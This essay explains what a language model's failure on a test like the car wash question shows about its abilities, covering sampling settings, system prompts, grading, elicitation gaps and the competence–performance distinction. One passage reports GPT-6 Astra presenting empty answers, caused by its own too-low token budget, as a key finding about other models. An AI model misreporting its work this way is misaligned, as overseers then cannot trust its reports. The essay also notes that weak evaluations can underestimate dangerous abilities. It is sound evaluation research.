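# What a failed test shows about an AI model's abilities

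## What a test of a language model measures

The car wash question is a short test of everyday reasoning for large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It spread on social media in February 2026. The usual wording begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ends "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) uses a distance of 100 meters, which doesn't change the answer. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a conflict between a conspicuous cue (the short distance) and an unstated requirement.

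The same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly another time. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich's article for the software company Opper, quotes two replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to an identical prompt about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. In one reply, the model wrote that the user must drive because the car needs to be at the car wash. In the other, it wrote that anyone could walk 50 meters in under a minute. Someone who saw only the second reply might conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot work out what a car wash requires, while someone who saw only the first would probably not doubt that it can.

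Each person has seen one output of a model under a particular test setup, not the ability itself. The test setup is everything about a test except the model and the question: the prompt around the question, the settings, the tools, the budget, the number of tries and the grading. A model that has the ability can still fail the test because of any of these.

### From the question to a score

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or words. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens. How it does so hardly matters for the car wash question, since all the words are common, but it matters more for tasks that depend on characters or layout. In 2023 researchers raised language models' scores on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles, by changing how the tokenizer cut up the grids. The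 models were the same, so the tokenizer had caused part of the earlier failure.

The model uses the list of tokens to compute a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the list and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Each pick therefore depends on the picks before it. If the reply opens with "Walk", the model computes the rest from a text that already recommends walking, and even a capable model may then generate arguments for walking when that is a poor answer.

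Li and colleagues measured the car wash decision at just this point. They used models whose inner numbers are open to inspection, added a fixed marker for the final answer after the question, and compared the two possible continuations:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

A positive *s* means that the model gives walking a higher probability than driving. Suppose *s* is 1. Walking is then about 2.7 times as probable as driving, and if these were the only two options, driving would have a probability of 27%. It is not obvious whether to call such a model able or unable to answer the question.

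What the user sees depends on how the software picks. Usually it draws at random according to the probabilities, which is why one prompt can yield different replies. anoopkcn, in *temperature and sampling*, gives a small example from programming: after the fragment "def calculate_", a model might assign 18% to "total", 12% to "sum" and 9% to "area". A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. If *z*ᵢ is the model's number for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

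*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

so that a high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. In the illustration above, driving has a 27% chance at temperature 1, 38% at temperature 2 and 12% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token every time, and "drive" never appears, though nothing about the model has changed. (Even then identical outputs are likely rather than certain, as anoopkcn notes.)

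Two more settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the K most probable tokens, according to *Request and Response*, Amazon's documentation for Claude models on AWS. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, highest first, until their combined probability reaches *p*. In the illustration, setting top-p to 0.7 would remove the 27% answer.

Random draws can also make a strong model look weak. A model that gives driving a 90% probability will still recommend walking in about one reply out of ten, and a tester who asks once may get that reply. Testers can't always turn the randomness off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for those models. Testers must then ask many times and count the successes, using measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of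 *k* tries succeeds.

Companies often place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see, before the user's question in the model's input. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the Claude apps do this at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version used in some chats with web search off. Instructions about tone, length or products can keep a model from using the one fact that matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model answered correctly with the study's reasoning instructions alone but mostly failed when they were placed inside a long commercial system prompt.

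Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out working before it answers. The working is added to the model's input tokens, so the final answer depends on it. If a model first writes that the user wants a clean car, it has that sentence in its input when it chooses between walking and driving. With little or no working, the same model has to choose from the question alone. The default effort setting, which affects how much working a model writes, differs between models. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a tester who uses the defaults compares the two at different effort levels.

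The car wash question needs no tools, but many tests do. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Without one, a model that could find a bug by running a program has to find it by reading the code. A faulty scaffold can lower a score more than a missing one. Requests to Claude Fable 5.2 return an error on every platform but one if a developer declares an older version of Anthropic's tool for operating a computer. A test script from the previous year might send that declaration, get the error and record a failed task, even though the model had produced no output.

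Length limits cause stranger-looking failures, such as blank replies. A token budget caps the text a model may read and write during a task. Developers usually set part of it with the max_tokens parameter, which Anthropic defines as the most tokens the model may generate before it stops. Reasoning counts toward that limit, so Anthropic warns that a request to Claude Fable 5.2 with a low limit can end after the reasoning and before any answer. The previous version, Fable 5.1, usually followed prompts such as "answer directly without deliberating", but Fable 5.2 still reasons first at medium effort and above. A test that ran well on the older model can therefore get blank replies from the newer one, and a grader who marks blanks as wrong will report a decline.

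The required form of the answer can also affect a test's result. A chat user gets free text. Wunderlich required a choice between "drive" and "walk" plus a field for reasoning. In their most controlled test, Li and colleagues required a first line with the letter A or B, varied which option came first, and excluded the few replies that broke the format. Another tester might have counted those replies as failures. A fixed format can also change the answer itself. If the model has to choose before it explains, the explanation can't affect the choice.

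Finally, a person or a program has to mark the reply. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* used text matching, with 14 patterns for a recommendation to drive and 9 for a recommendation to walk. Simple text matching can reject a correct reply, because "Don't walk" contains the word "walk". It can also accept a wrong one. Wunderlich quotes a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 that advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. A search for "drive" would count that reply as correct.

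AI judges can grade more flexibly, but they make errors too. Li and colleagues used another language model to grade free-text replies, and two human annotators agreed with it on 89.7% of a sample of 300. The researchers also altered some questions so that the hidden requirement no longer applied. For example, a user who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash may as well walk. A judge that had been given the original requirement marked nearly every correct answer to these altered questions as wrong.

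A grader needs a rule for replies that are partly right. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They marked a reply as a failure if it pointed out the problem but still gave a plan. The rule is defensible because the plan is useless, but a researcher testing whether the model noticed the problem would have marked the same reply as a success.

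### One name, several setups

A screenshot of a failed test typically shows the name of a product, which often doesn't identify the model or how long it thought. In late 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free users and GPT-6 Sol as the model for eligible paying users, who can set how long it thinks on a scale from Instant to Extra High (the top level only on some plans). When a user reaches a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another available model. Two people who report that "ChatGPT said walk" may therefore have tested different models, or the same model with very different amounts of thinking. The free tier's default model and limits can also change over time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*.

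A full model name helps identify what was tested, but it is not always enough. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chat and left a different version, under the same name, in the company's Work and Codex products. Developers who use a model through its programming interface (API) may get yet another setup, because they write their own system prompt, or none, and choose the effort level and the cap on length. Anthropic's changes to the system prompt in its apps, for instance, do not apply to its API. A failure in the app may therefore not recur through the API, and a developer who cannot reproduce it has not shown that the original report was false.

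### What may be inferred from a failure

Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the main techniques: prompting the model to plan or divide up a task, giving it tools, generating several answers and choosing the best, adding scaffolds, and having groups of model instances criticize one another's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training would have.

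The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it would have got with better elicitation. If a model scores 40% with a bare question and 70% with time to reason, the first test had a gap of at least 30 points. The gap may be larger, because 70% is only the best score observed so far. A false negative occurs when a model fails a test of an ability it has. Whether a given failure is a false negative depends on what it takes to have an ability, which researchers disagree about.

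There are three main views:

- A failure on a question this simple reveals that the model lacks an ability which its successes elsewhere had seemed to demonstrate.
- A failure shows only what this particular test drew out, and the model may well have the ability all the same.
- An ability is a rate of success under stated conditions, so a failure is one data point about that rate under those conditions.

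Writers disagree about what failing the car wash question shows. In *The Car Wash Test*, the blogger thinkingaides says the question exposes a "structural gap" in how models reason. Wu and colleagues describe failures of this type as a matter of "elicitation, not competence". Wunderlich's view changes within a single article. He first writes of some models that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them", then sorts models by how often they succeed, and later writes that models "don't fail because they lack the capability".

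The choice between these views has practical consequences, most clearly when the ability is dangerous. Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computer networks, sees it fail, and releases it. If the model failed because of a poor prompt or a small budget, a more patient attacker may get it to succeed. One of the AI Security Institute's main reasons for working on elicitation is that weak tests may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do with a model.

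The opposite mistake is to dismiss failures that users will keep encountering. A company might see its model succeed with a careful prompt, conclude that it has the ability, and deploy it under ordinary conditions where it often fails. Wunderlich considers models that succeed only some of the time the most dangerous for commercial use, because they can pass an evaluation and then fail unpredictably in service. A model with an 80% success rate can produce the right answer, but it still gets one request in five wrong.

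## The case that a simple failure reveals a missing ability

Critics of language models were collecting easy questions that the models got wrong long before the car wash question. Two of the most prominent, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, reported their tests of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). OpenAI had described the model that May but had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received instead of replying like a chat assistant, so most of the tests were openings of short stories, and Marcus and Davis judged whether the continuation made sense.

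Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half and remove the top half. In a third, it had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. When asked where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, it produced "I have a lot of clothes." It also failed to follow a story from a 1972 doctoral thesis about buying a top for Jack, who already has one.

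They concluded that GPT-3 was "not a reliable interpreter of the world". In their account, such a model learns how people use words in relation to other words, but nothing about the things those words stand for. They argued that the juice story ended in death because that ending often follows sentences like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." A system that understood the situation would have worked out whether the two juices are dangerous together.

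Marcus and Davis also published a full list of their experiments and explained how they chose them. They had tried prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game handled reasonably. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among the 157 examples listed, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". The numbers can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed at everyday reasoning. But nearly half of the examples were successes (a rough share, because the list included near duplicates), even though the selection had favored prompts that failed in the game. At least some of the failures in the game therefore seem to have depended on the setup.

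### The arguments

The main argument for the view concerns trivial cases:

- Premise 1: A system with a general ability can handle the trivial cases that fall under it.
- Premise 2: The model fails a trivial case.
- Conclusion: The model lacks the general ability, however well it does on harder cases.

People reason this way about each other. If a student hands in a correct solution to a hard equation and then can't solve 2*x* = 6, the teacher suspects that someone else solved the hard one.

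If Premise 1 means that an able system *always* handles trivial cases, it is false of people, who sometimes get easy questions wrong, including the car wash question. The premise is plausible if it means *usually*, but then one failure doesn't prove the conclusion. A tester would need to show that the model often fails trivial cases.

The word "trivial" is also a problem, because it usually means easy for a person. Language models learn from far more writing than anyone could read, so what is easy for them may differ from what is easy for us. Defenders of the view can use this objection to support their case. If a model succeeds at tasks that people find hard and fails at tasks that people find easy, its successes probably don't come from the same abilities as a person's, and a high exam score doesn't imply the everyday competence that it would in a person. This is a good reason to distrust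 exam scores, but a weaker reason to think that the model has no ability of the kind tested.

Another argument is that failures should be better evidence about a model's abilities than successes are. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the test questions and answers, so a model can succeed from memory alone. Memory seldom causes a failure on an easy question.

Failing an easy question is strong evidence of a missing ability only if models with the ability rarely fail such questions for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with the ability passes an easy question 95% of the time, and a model without it passes 50% of the time because it has seen similar text. A pass is then only 1.9 times as likely from the able model (0.95 / 0.50), while a failure is ten times as likely from the unable one (0.50 / 0.05). Someone who thought the two cases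 equally likely before the test should, after one failure, put the chance that the ability is missing at 91%. But if awkward wording and unlucky sampling make the able model fail 40% of the time, a failure is only 1.25 times as likely from the unable model (0.50 / 0.40), and the chance is 56%.

Memory can help a model succeed, but it can also directly cause failures. If a tester changes a famous riddle so that its answer changes, a model may still give the original answer. Defenders of the view would call this a failure of reasoning, and they may be right, even though the wrong answer came from memory.

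### The dispute over rewording

Other early users had a very different impression of GPT-3. The gwern.net page *GPT 3* collects samples from a week of experiments, and its writer found chatting with the model "uncannily like chatting with a human". Admirers often responded to published failures by rewording the prompt until GPT-3 got it right.

Marcus and Davis expected this reply and supplied an example themselves. They introduced the juice story by explaining that some of the following actions have serious consequences and others are fine, and that the task is to say whether each mixture is dangerous. Given the options "dangerous" and "safe", GPT-3 correctly chose "safe".

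They did not accept this as a defence of the model. They argued that a person who understands that grape juice is harmless can say so without special wording, whereas nobody can know in advance which wording will work for GPT-3. They compared the optimist to someone who is sure that "there must be a pony in here somewhere". They also rejected the idea that the language of the prompt had merely confused GPT-3, because its grammar was fine.

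The example doesn't clearly support either side. With two options, a model that picks at random is right half the time, so one correct choice is weak evidence of knowledge. But the new prompt also changed the task. The original task was to continue a story, and in stories a mysterious drink often is poison, so a novelist who knows that grape juice is harmless might still write "You are now dead." The new task was to give a true answer. A person would also need to know which task was intended, although most people would need very little information to guess.

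Marcus and Davis have a further point that isn't affected by this objection. If only an expert can find the wording that works, an ordinary user gets little from the ability. It's worse if the expert has to try prompts until the right answer appears, since a user who doesn't know whether a mixture is safe can't tell which answer is right. But this point concerns how useful the model is, not whether it has the ability. GPT-3 was a poor source of advice on drinks in 2020 whether or not a better setup could bring out some knowledge of grape juice. A developer can also find a good wording once and put it in a system prompt, so that users need no expertise.

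### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

In 2024 a team at Apple tested the memorization argument in *GSM-Symbolic*, which builds on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems that had been online since 2021. The team turned 100 of the problems into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. This gave 50 test sets of 100 questions, all needing the same steps as the originals. A model should do about equally well on the old and new versions if it had learned the method, but worse on the new ones if it had partly memorized the originals.

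Most models did do worse, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names. Several small models lost many points, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, lost less than one. Scores also varied between sets of 100. For Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

That spread looks damning but could be chance. Suppose that a model has an 80% probability of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. Its score on a set of 100 then has a standard deviation of

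√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The drop from the original questions to the new ones is better evidence of memorization, at least for the small models, though some of it may come from harder arithmetic with the new numbers.

Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. On questions of this type, the worst-affected model lost about 65 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with a reasoning mode, lost 17.5, falling from about 95% to 77%. Putting solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, into the prompt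 hardly helped, so the failures are hard to blame on an unlucky prompt.

The researchers suggested that the models were not reasoning logically but reproducing steps from their training data. In school problems nearly every number matters, so a model that had learned to use every number would make just this mistake. As evidence of a specific weakness in 2024 models, the result is strong. It fits less well with the claim that the ability was simply missing, because o1-preview still got about three in four of the altered questions right. (Some of the same researchers made a related case in 2025 with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.)

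These numbers can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026. In a more recent check on memorization, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game almost ten years old. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. They could have learned much of this from a decade of writing about the game, so the researchers repeated the test with a sequel that came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs in the sequel and 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that the model plays the new game better. But a model that relied on memory alone should have done badly on the sequel, and GPT-6 Astra did not. Top human players still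 do far better, winning an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel.

### Failures in late 2026

People still argue from trivial cases. The blogger thinkingaides described the car wash question as exposing a "structural gap", reasoning much as Marcus and Davis did six years earlier that only a missing ability could explain failure on such an easy question. Simple failures seem to be getting harder to find in the newest models, however. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls AI "jagged" when it is expert at some things and poor at others. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch, he wrote that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", though it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

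In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models longer tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against Epoch's standard for its employees. None of the models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the failures depend partly on how high Epoch's standard is.

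A round of tests published in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of grading criteria that the output met. A score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. It also doesn't mean the model is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the criteria it met may be the easy ones.

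Models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that called for judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a clean one. In the November tests, Hong found that models doing research reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for elicitation because generating several answers won't help much if the model is bad at choosing the best one.

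In the October round, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, mistaking a fault in its own test setup for a lack of ability in those models.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. A budget that large makes it less likely that the models failed only because they lacked resources.

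All of this supports the claim that a current model can fail repeatedly under good conditions. It doesn't directly support the argument from trivial cases, because designing an informative experiment isn't trivial. A model that fails at it may understand what an experiment is but lack research judgment. Even in these tests, the models in the October round didn't get comments on a draft or another try, as an employee usually would.

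### What became of the earlier failures

Many published failures have disappeared in later models. A post on a statistics blog, *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), describes an early example, in which GPT-3 was asked about a supposed correlation with Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier responded with nonsense about the prices of corn and krill, but in March 2022 it gave the same sensible answer every time: "There is no known reason for this correlation." The post's title suggests that OpenAI had fixed the answers to the particular questions on which critics had embarrassed it.

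Longer tasks show a similar trend. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, AI can complete from start to finish. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Hong and colleagues recount that a researcher at Epoch tried to hand over his own tasks to AI one February, and it failed all of them. By October the group had dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

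This record is strong evidence against a claim critics have often made or implied, that more training of the same general kind would not remove the failures. Marcus and Davis wrote that a hundred times more data had helped GPT-3 "but only a bit", and that its fundamental flaws remained. Their assessment turned out to be a poor guide to later language models.

The record says much less about whether the critics were right about GPT-3 in 2020. A later success could have any of several causes:

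- The later model learned something that the earlier one had not. The earlier failure was then a true sign of a missing ability.
- The developer trained the model on the published question, or on close copies of it. The earlier failure may have been a true sign, and the later success shows little about the general ability.
- Better elicitation brought out an ability that was there all along. The earlier failure was then a false negative.

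These causes can be hard to separate even when we know everything a company did. In January 2022, two months before the blog post, OpenAI made new versions of GPT-3 the default for developers. It had trained them further on answers that people wrote and on people's ratings of the model's outputs. This training involved new learning and could have included patches for particular questions. OpenAI also suggested that it partly unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts.

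Researchers can sometimes tell the causes apart by experiment. To check for a patch, they can write new questions that need the same reasoning as the famous one but share none of its wording. If the model passes only the famous one, a patch is likely. To check for a false negative, they have to retest the old model with better prompts or more attempts, because a newer model's success doesn't show what the old one could do. That test is probably no longer possible for GPT-3, since OpenAI shut down the original models in January 2024.

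Defenders of the view can also argue that the same weakness remains even as the examples change. Developers fix the failure on the juice story, and a few years later the car wash question appears. This argument has some merit, since new simple failures kept turning up through early 2026. But people share the failures, not the thousands of easy questions that a model gets right, so we would expect a steady supply of embarrassing examples even if failures were becoming rare. If defenders also dismiss every repaired failure as a patch, no improvement could count against their view. A fairer test would be to write many new easy questions for each generation of models, before anyone knows which ones the models will miss, and see whether the failure rate falls.

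## The case that a failure shows only what the test drew out

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native speaker of English may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" although she knows the past tense of "swim". She may also fail to understand "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" because it overloads her memory, even though it follows rules she uses every day. But if she can't understand a sentence of Mandarin, she probably doesn't know the language.

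Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction when they compare machines with people. Part of his case comes from research on infants. Babies stare longer at an object floating in midair than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they know about gravity, even though they drop their toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. He adds that they may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

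Performance can also be better than competence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 talk, retells the story of a German horse called Clever Hans. In 1904 Hans was famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse was using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. A language model that repeats a memorized answer similarly gets the question right without the ability it was meant to test.

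### Auxiliary factors

Critics of AI are used to this second kind of mismatch. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that language model researchers apply the distinction almost entirely in that direction, looking for hidden explanations when a model succeeds but taking its failures at face value.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without mentioning knowledge, to avoid the objection that only people can know things. Performance is how well a system's behavior meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An auxiliary factor is anything that affects performance on the test but isn't part of that competence.

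A model that has an ability will succeed if no auxiliary factor gets in the way. So if a model fails, either it lacks the ability or an auxiliary factor got in the way, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means a missing ability. They consider both successes and failures "only defeasible evidence", meaning that further evidence can overturn the conclusions we draw from them.

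This is a good reply to anyone who treats every failure as proof of a missing ability, but it doesn't answer a more careful critic who thinks that failures on easy questions *usually* come from missing abilities. To answer that critic, defenders need evidence that auxiliary factors often cause such failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of factor: limits on computation, interference between mechanisms, and extra task demands.

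Limits on computation restrict how much work a model can do before it answers. A small token budget is the familiar case, but the experimental model Huginn-0125 is a clearer example. It can do more work without writing any of it down, by refining its internal state for as many rounds as researchers choose. In one test question, someone is putting glow sticks into jars and has to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few rounds, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks". After more rounds on the same question, the same model gave the higher probability to "glow sticks", the correct answer. Its scores on whole sets of reasoning questions also rose with more rounds, which is stronger evidence than a single two-choice question, where the answer might flip by luck.

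Interference occurs when a model has a mechanism that solves the problem but another process disrupts it. The evidence comes from small networks that learned modular addition, the kind of sum we do on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. One such network first memorized the sums in its training data and then developed a general method of adding. For a while it still did badly on new sums because the memorized answers interfered. Its scores improved when further training removed them. Researchers had examined the network's inner workings and knew that the method was already there, so this is unusually direct evidence of failure despite competence. But the network did nothing except add, and it's hard to know how often interference happens in a large model. In Li and colleagues' account of the car wash question, the short distance competes with the need to bring the car. This would be interference if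 the model had a working mechanism for taking that need into account, but the account is equally consistent with the model having only a weak one.

### Asking about grammar

Extra task demands have the most experimental evidence, much of it about grammar. There are at least two ways to test whether a language model can tell, as most people can, that "Every child have studied" is wrong.

A tester can ask the model which of two sentences is better English. Or the tester can read the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves. For most current language models, the probability of a sentence with tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ is

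*P*(sentence) = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂ | *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given the ones before it. The model passes if "Every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The two sentences differ in only one word, so length and subject matter can't explain the difference.

Asking the model is the more demanding test because it has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and connect its preference to the label "1" or "2". A model could learn when English speakers write "has" without learning to do any of this.

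In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the two methods on three small models from Google's Flan-T5 family and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For grammar, they used 735 pairs of sentences from two existing collections, covering subject-verb agreement and other topics. They worded the question in three ways and, when they showed both sentences at once, tried both orders. They also tested whether the models could predict the last word of a sentence and tell plausible sentences from implausible ones.

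Reading the probabilities gave the best results in nearly every comparison. When the researchers showed one sentence at a time and asked whether it was good English, instead of showing the sentences side by side, every model that did better than chance became less accurate. Testing only with single sentences would therefore have underestimated these models. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure on this kind of prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

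A smaller experiment in Chinese was an exception. On pairs of sentences, GPT-3.5 was right about 80% of the time when the researchers asked it questions and 60% when they read its probabilities instead. They suggest that the Chinese text in the questions may have helped because the model was developed mainly for English. So reading probabilities can also underestimate a model's competence, even though it seems to be a less demanding test.

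The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. Hu and Levy read him as arguing that a model always computes the same next-word probabilities from the same text, so those probabilities don't hide any greater ability. A person who stumbles over a sentence can take more time, but Katzir wrote in 2023 that further time and resources "are of no use" to a language model. That claim looks weaker now, since models with a reasoning mode often do better when they write more before answering. His point about probabilities doesn't settle the matter either, because the same model computes different probabilities from a sentence alone than from a question about that sentence, and someone still has to decide which to count as its knowledge of grammar.

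A critic could define competence in grammar as the ability to judge sentences on request. A model that can't do this would lack competence by that definition, however well it writes. Hu and Levy's results don't refute the definition, but they mean a critic who uses it can't then conclude that the model hasn't learned the patterns of English.

### Smaller and larger models

If extra demands hide abilities, they may hide them more in some models than in others. A young child may fail a test because it requires remembering the instructions, which an older child can do easily. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that less capable models would likewise show a larger gap between their scores on more and less demanding tests of the same ability.

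They tested 13 openly available models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. None had received further training to follow instructions. For tests scored as right or wrong, they measured the gap in log odds:

gap = ln[*a* / (1 − *a*)] − ln[*b* / (1 − *b*)]

Here *a* is accuracy on the less demanding test and *b* is accuracy on the more demanding one. A model that scores 80% and 55% has a gap of about 1.2, while one that scores 90% and 85% has a gap of about 0.5. The table lists the four abilities tested.

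| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test | Did model size affect the gap as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | Write the missing digits in a pattern | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Answer freely | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | No significant effect |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read the probability of the next word | Yes (p = 0.005) |
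| Grammar | Say which sentence is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The grammar result barely meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and one family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't follow the pattern. But Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training and found that its abilities in analogy and word prediction showed up earlier on the less demanding tests.

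The ability that showed no significant effect is the closest to the car wash question. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. The smaller ones slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but much more strongly preferred odd answers that were neither. A test that compares only the correct and tempting answers would credit such a model with overcoming a tendency that it may never have had. Making a test less demanding can therefore create false successes as well as remove false failures.

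These were modest models even in 2024, so the results shouldn't be taken to describe the leading models of late 2026. If the trend continues, the demands Hu and Frank studied should matter less for those models, and a failure on an easy question would be harder to blame on them, which would help the critics somewhat. But larger models may have trouble with other demands that these tests weren't designed to find.

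### People with practice, models without

Unequal conditions can also distort a comparison between models and people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared language models with people on sentences that have clauses inside other clauses. In "The keys that the man near the dogs holds are rusty", for example, the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although "man" and "dogs" come in between. The researchers found that people did better than the models on difficult sentences of this type.

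Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the test sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, he repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompts. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

The examples could have taught the models the task rather than revealing what they already knew, but the people's training could have taught them something too. Lampinen's result is therefore strong evidence against the original claim that people were better at handling these sentences, because that claim depended on an unequal comparison. It's weaker evidence about what the models could have done with no examples.

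### Newer models and colored grids

More recently, Mitchell's group used ConceptARC to test OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini, all leading reasoning models in 2025. ConceptARC is a set of grid puzzles similar to those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus but simpler. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid.

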